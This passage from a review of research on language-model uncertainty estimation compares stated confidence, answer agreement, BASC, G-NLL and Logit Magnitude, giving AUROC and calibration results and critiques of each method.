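Here $\hat c$ is the agreement score and $\bar v$ is the mean stated confidence of the answers that match the most frequent one. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. Suppose a model answers Melbourne twice, with stated confidences of 90% and 70%. The agreement score is 1, the mean stated confidence is 0.8 and the combined score is 0.9. If the second answer is Sydney instead, the agreement score is 0.5 and the program breaks the tie at random. The combined score is 0.7 if it picks Melbourne and 0.6 if it picks Sydney.

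These are the AUROC values, averaged over the three models and the tasks in each group:

| Subject | Answers per question | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.713 | – | – |
| | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| | 5 | 0.797 | 0.761 | 0.868 |
| | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| STEM | 1 | 0.738 | – | – |
| | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| | 5 | 0.779 | 0.732 | 0.815 |
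| | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 1 | 0.685 | – | – |
| | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| | 5 | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.764 |
| | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

In all three subject groups, the combined score from two answers beats either signal alone from eight answers. It also does so on 14 of the 17 tasks, though the margin on GSM8K is only 0.002. The exceptions are law, GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper describes the number of answers used for the single signals as "much larger", but the maximum is eight.

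The gain of up to 12 points reported in the abstract is for mathematics, and it compares the combined score from two answers with stated confidence from one. Part of that gain comes from averaging two stated confidence values. When both methods use two answers, adding agreement to stated confidence raises AUROC by 0.108 in mathematics and by about 0.045 in the other two groups.

The researchers tested the combined score only for ranking, and it is probably a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. When two answers to a question with one right answer disagree, at most one is correct, so a random choice between them is right at most half the time. Even then, the combined score is above 0.5 whenever the stated confidence is above 0.5, as in the Sydney example.

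### Why the second answer helps

With two answers, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions get the same score. Suppose the two answers match on 80% of the questions the model gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, agreement ranks the right answer higher in 40% of the pairs and ties in 50%, for an AUROC of 0.65. If stated confidence ranks the right answer higher in 70% of the tied pairs, the AUROC rises to 0.75.

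The combined score works almost exactly like this. With equal weights, a question with two different answers can outrank one with two matching answers only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher. This helps explain why the choice of $\lambda$ hardly mattered in the experiment. With two answers and any $\lambda$ between two thirds and 1, questions with matching answers rank first and stated confidence only breaks ties, so the ranking doesn't change.

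The second answer helped only by showing which answers were doubtful. It did not make the models more accurate, because the program had no better way to settle a disagreement than choosing at random.

The rank correlation between agreement and stated confidence was lowest with two answers and rose as more were sampled. The Tartu researchers take this as a sign that each signal contains information the other lacks when few answers are sampled. But agreement between two answers is too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. The correlation would be low even if both signals measured the same underlying uncertainty, and combining them would still help by averaging out some of the noise.

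### Is mathematics different?

The combined score improved most in mathematics. The researchers suggest this is because developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematical problems. The evidence for this is weak. AIME contributed only 60 problems, and gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right with a single answer, so its AUROC depended on two or three errors. Without AIME, the gain in mathematics falls from 0.129 to 0.079. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that also supplied most of the other tasks, the gain was 0.068, close to the STEM average of 0.064.

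The main experiment told the model to base its confidence on signs of doubt such as hedging and self-correction. In mathematics, simply asking for a confidence number raised AUROC by about 0.04, so the one-answer baseline there was weaker than it needed to be. The researchers also tried having the model judge its finished reasoning in a separate pass. None of the three versions came close to the combined score from two answers, although the extra pass can take as much computation as a second answer.

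In law, however, agreement was a better single signal than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.668 compared with 0.594 when eight answers were sampled. Agreement alone was weaker when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly with the same total number of tokens. This could be because reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often, as Althoubi found.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

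Stated confidence can rank answers well and still be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The direction of the error depended on difficulty. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

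The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. It gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the actual probability, so the test needs no correctness labels. The models' stated confidence rose with the actual probability, but not enough. For a range of one year, they stated 34% on average when the actual probability was 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%.

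This makes stated confidence hard to correct with a single adjustment. Subtracting nine points would fix the average over all questions, but it would worsen the underconfidence on easy ones.

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. They also rounded less, with 61% of their confidence values at multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models. Less rounding leaves fewer ties, which should help in ranking answers by confidence. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the chat models included older and smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. LifeEval also differs from most factual questions because a model that has learned the life tables can calculate the answer.

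Stated confidence can still be better calibrated than agreement. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters grade students' science answers by deciding whether each met a given requirement. The mean ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for agreement among five verdicts and 0.235 for the probability of the verdict token.

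Agreement did badly because the models almost never changed their verdict. All five verdicts matched in 89.5% of cases, so mean agreement was about 0.97, while accuracy was about 74%. That gap accounts for practically all of the ECE. Agreement is also poorly suited to this task because it can't fall below 0.6 when five samples have only two possible verdicts. In the comparison of commercial models, where most questions were open-ended, stated confidence had the lowest ECE in only three of 15 model-benchmark pairs.

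In grading, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement but was still poor at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones. For the four largest models, the mean AUROC was 0.63 for stated confidence and 0.55 for agreement. Even in the best cases, a school that wanted at most 5% errors could leave only 11% to 20% of the grading decisions to the model. On one of the three datasets, the smaller models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement but a worse Brier score.

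### Learning from pairs of answers

A user can sample pairs of answers in advance and then get a confidence score from a single answer. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) set up their method, BASC, by sampling two answers to each of a few hundred questions and recording only whether they match. BASC needs no correctness labels.

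One matching pair says little about one question, but many pairs together are informative. Let $U$ be any score computed from the first answer, such as its average token probability. Let $S$ be the true chance that a new answer would match the first, and let $B$ be 1 if the second answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

If 100 answers have a token probability near 0.9 and the second answer matches for 70 of them, 0.70 is a reasonable estimate of the average true agreement for answers with that score. BASC smooths these estimates with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. If three neighbouring groups of equal size have match rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the method merges the last two and gives both 0.65.

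The score $U$ can be an existing one, or BASC can train a small predictor of agreement on half of the questions and use the other half for the correction. The predictor's input is either the model's internal state or a separate model's embedding of the question and response, which requires only their text.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics and three question-answering datasets. They used 400 questions per dataset for calibration and 600 for testing. The averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset were:

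| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC, token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC, internal state, two answers per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC, separate embedding model | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.705 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same method trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

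BASC greatly reduced calibration error with 800 sampled answers per dataset, or 1,400 for the embedding version, which used five answers per question to train its predictor. Its ECE was lower than that of agreement among 100 answers, although BASC is only meant to estimate that agreement. This is probably because the pooled scores vary less, so more overconfidence and underconfidence cancels out within each bin. The Brier score and AUROC show that the 100 answers still contained much more information about individual questions.

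Stated confidence did worse in Zollo and colleagues' experiment than in the Tartu experiment, even though they chose the best of ten prompts for it. Their models were mostly smaller, and they asked for the confidence in a separate response. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.135 on mathematics, where the models were usually right, and 0.401 on question answering. This fits the effect of difficulty that Michael and colleagues found.

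BASC's mathematical guarantee covers only how well the score matches agreement. If a model repeats the same wrong answers, the score will be too high. The guaranteed bound on the error also shrinks slowly, roughly with $n^{-1/6}$ for $n$ calibration questions, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose at the sizes they used.

Correction can also make calibration worse on new kinds of question. When the researchers calibrated on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other, the corrected token probability had an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected one. The version that used the model's internal state did better, with an ECE of 0.095.

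### Scoring one answer by its probability

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, use one answer and no calibration questions. The model generates the answer by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. The score, G-NLL, is the negative logarithm of the answer's sequence probability:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t} \ln \max_{y}\, p(y \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

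If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its sequence probability is 0.72 and its G-NLL is 0.33.

In theory, the right measure of uncertainty depends on the scoring rule. Scoring a model's predictions by the logarithm of their probability gives entropy, which depends on every text the model could write. Scoring them by whether the most likely text is correct gives one minus the probability of that text. This measure needs only one text, and greedy decoding usually finds one that is close to the most likely. In simulations with short texts and a vocabulary of 20 tokens, greedy decoding estimated the largest probability accurately in most cases, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied a lot.

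The experiment used four Llama 3.1 models and two Falcon Mamba models on TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open. Over 18 combinations of model, answer style and labelling method, G-NLL had a mean AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of five entropy measures, each using ten answers. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 combinations, and its lead was statistically significant in five of those.

Part of this lead may come from how the answers were marked. When short answers were marked by word overlap, G-NLL beat the best entropy measure by an average of about 0.013. When Llama 3.1 70B judged the same answers, the lead shrank to about 0.005. Santilli and colleagues found that word overlap favours scores that penalise long answers, which could explain the drop. For full sentences, which allow many wordings, G-NLL did best for only three of the six models, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65.

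G-NLL also has the advantage of describing the very answer that the researchers graded, whereas the entropy measures describe ten others.

The method needs token probabilities, and the study did not include reasoning models. It is difficult to apply to them because the final answer usually follows from text the model has already written. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the token "C" in the answer line is almost certain whether or not C is right. Michael and colleagues had this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, but warned that the written reasoning biases the token probabilities. In tests by Zollo and colleagues, the average probability of the final answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.622, lower than the AUROC for the whole response.

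### Scoring an unfinished answer

Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, try to score an answer before the model has finished writing it. Their measure, Logit Magnitude, uses the raw scores of the candidate tokens instead of their probabilities. For each token written, it takes the $K$ highest raw scores $z_k$, sets negative ones to zero and computes

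$$u = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(z_k, 0)^2}$$

The uncertainty of the answer is the average of the $M$ largest values of $u$ so far. Scoring stops when no new token has entered this top group for a set number of steps.

For Qwen3.5 4B on CoQA, stopping early gave an AUROC of 0.791 after an average of 16.3 tokens, compared with 0.793 for the full 19.4. On NewsQA, which asks about news articles, it gave 0.750 after 11.7 tokens, compared with 0.751 for the full 15.7. Stopping early therefore used 16% fewer tokens on CoQA and 25% fewer on NewsQA, with almost no loss in AUROC. Agreement among several answers gave a slightly higher AUROC on NewsQA, 0.766, but used more than ten times as many tokens.

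The researchers also trained a small network to predict Logit Magnitude from the question alone, before the model writes anything. On NewsQA, the network reached an AUROC of 0.717 for the same model. Such a predictor could send hard questions to a stronger model, but it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Logit Magnitude requires raw scores, which even services that provide token probabilities may not offer. Adding a constant to all the raw scores leaves every token probability unchanged but changes $u$, so values of $u$ from different models aren't comparable. The method failed for Llama 3 on questions about medical records, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated raw scores. They tested ranking but not calibration.

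Stopping the score early saves nothing unless the system also stops generating answers that look doubtful. The saving would matter most for reasoning models, whose answers are long. The answers in this experiment averaged between 9 and 43 tokens, so the results don't show whether a wrong conclusion can be detected from the first few hundred tokens of a long chain of reasoning.
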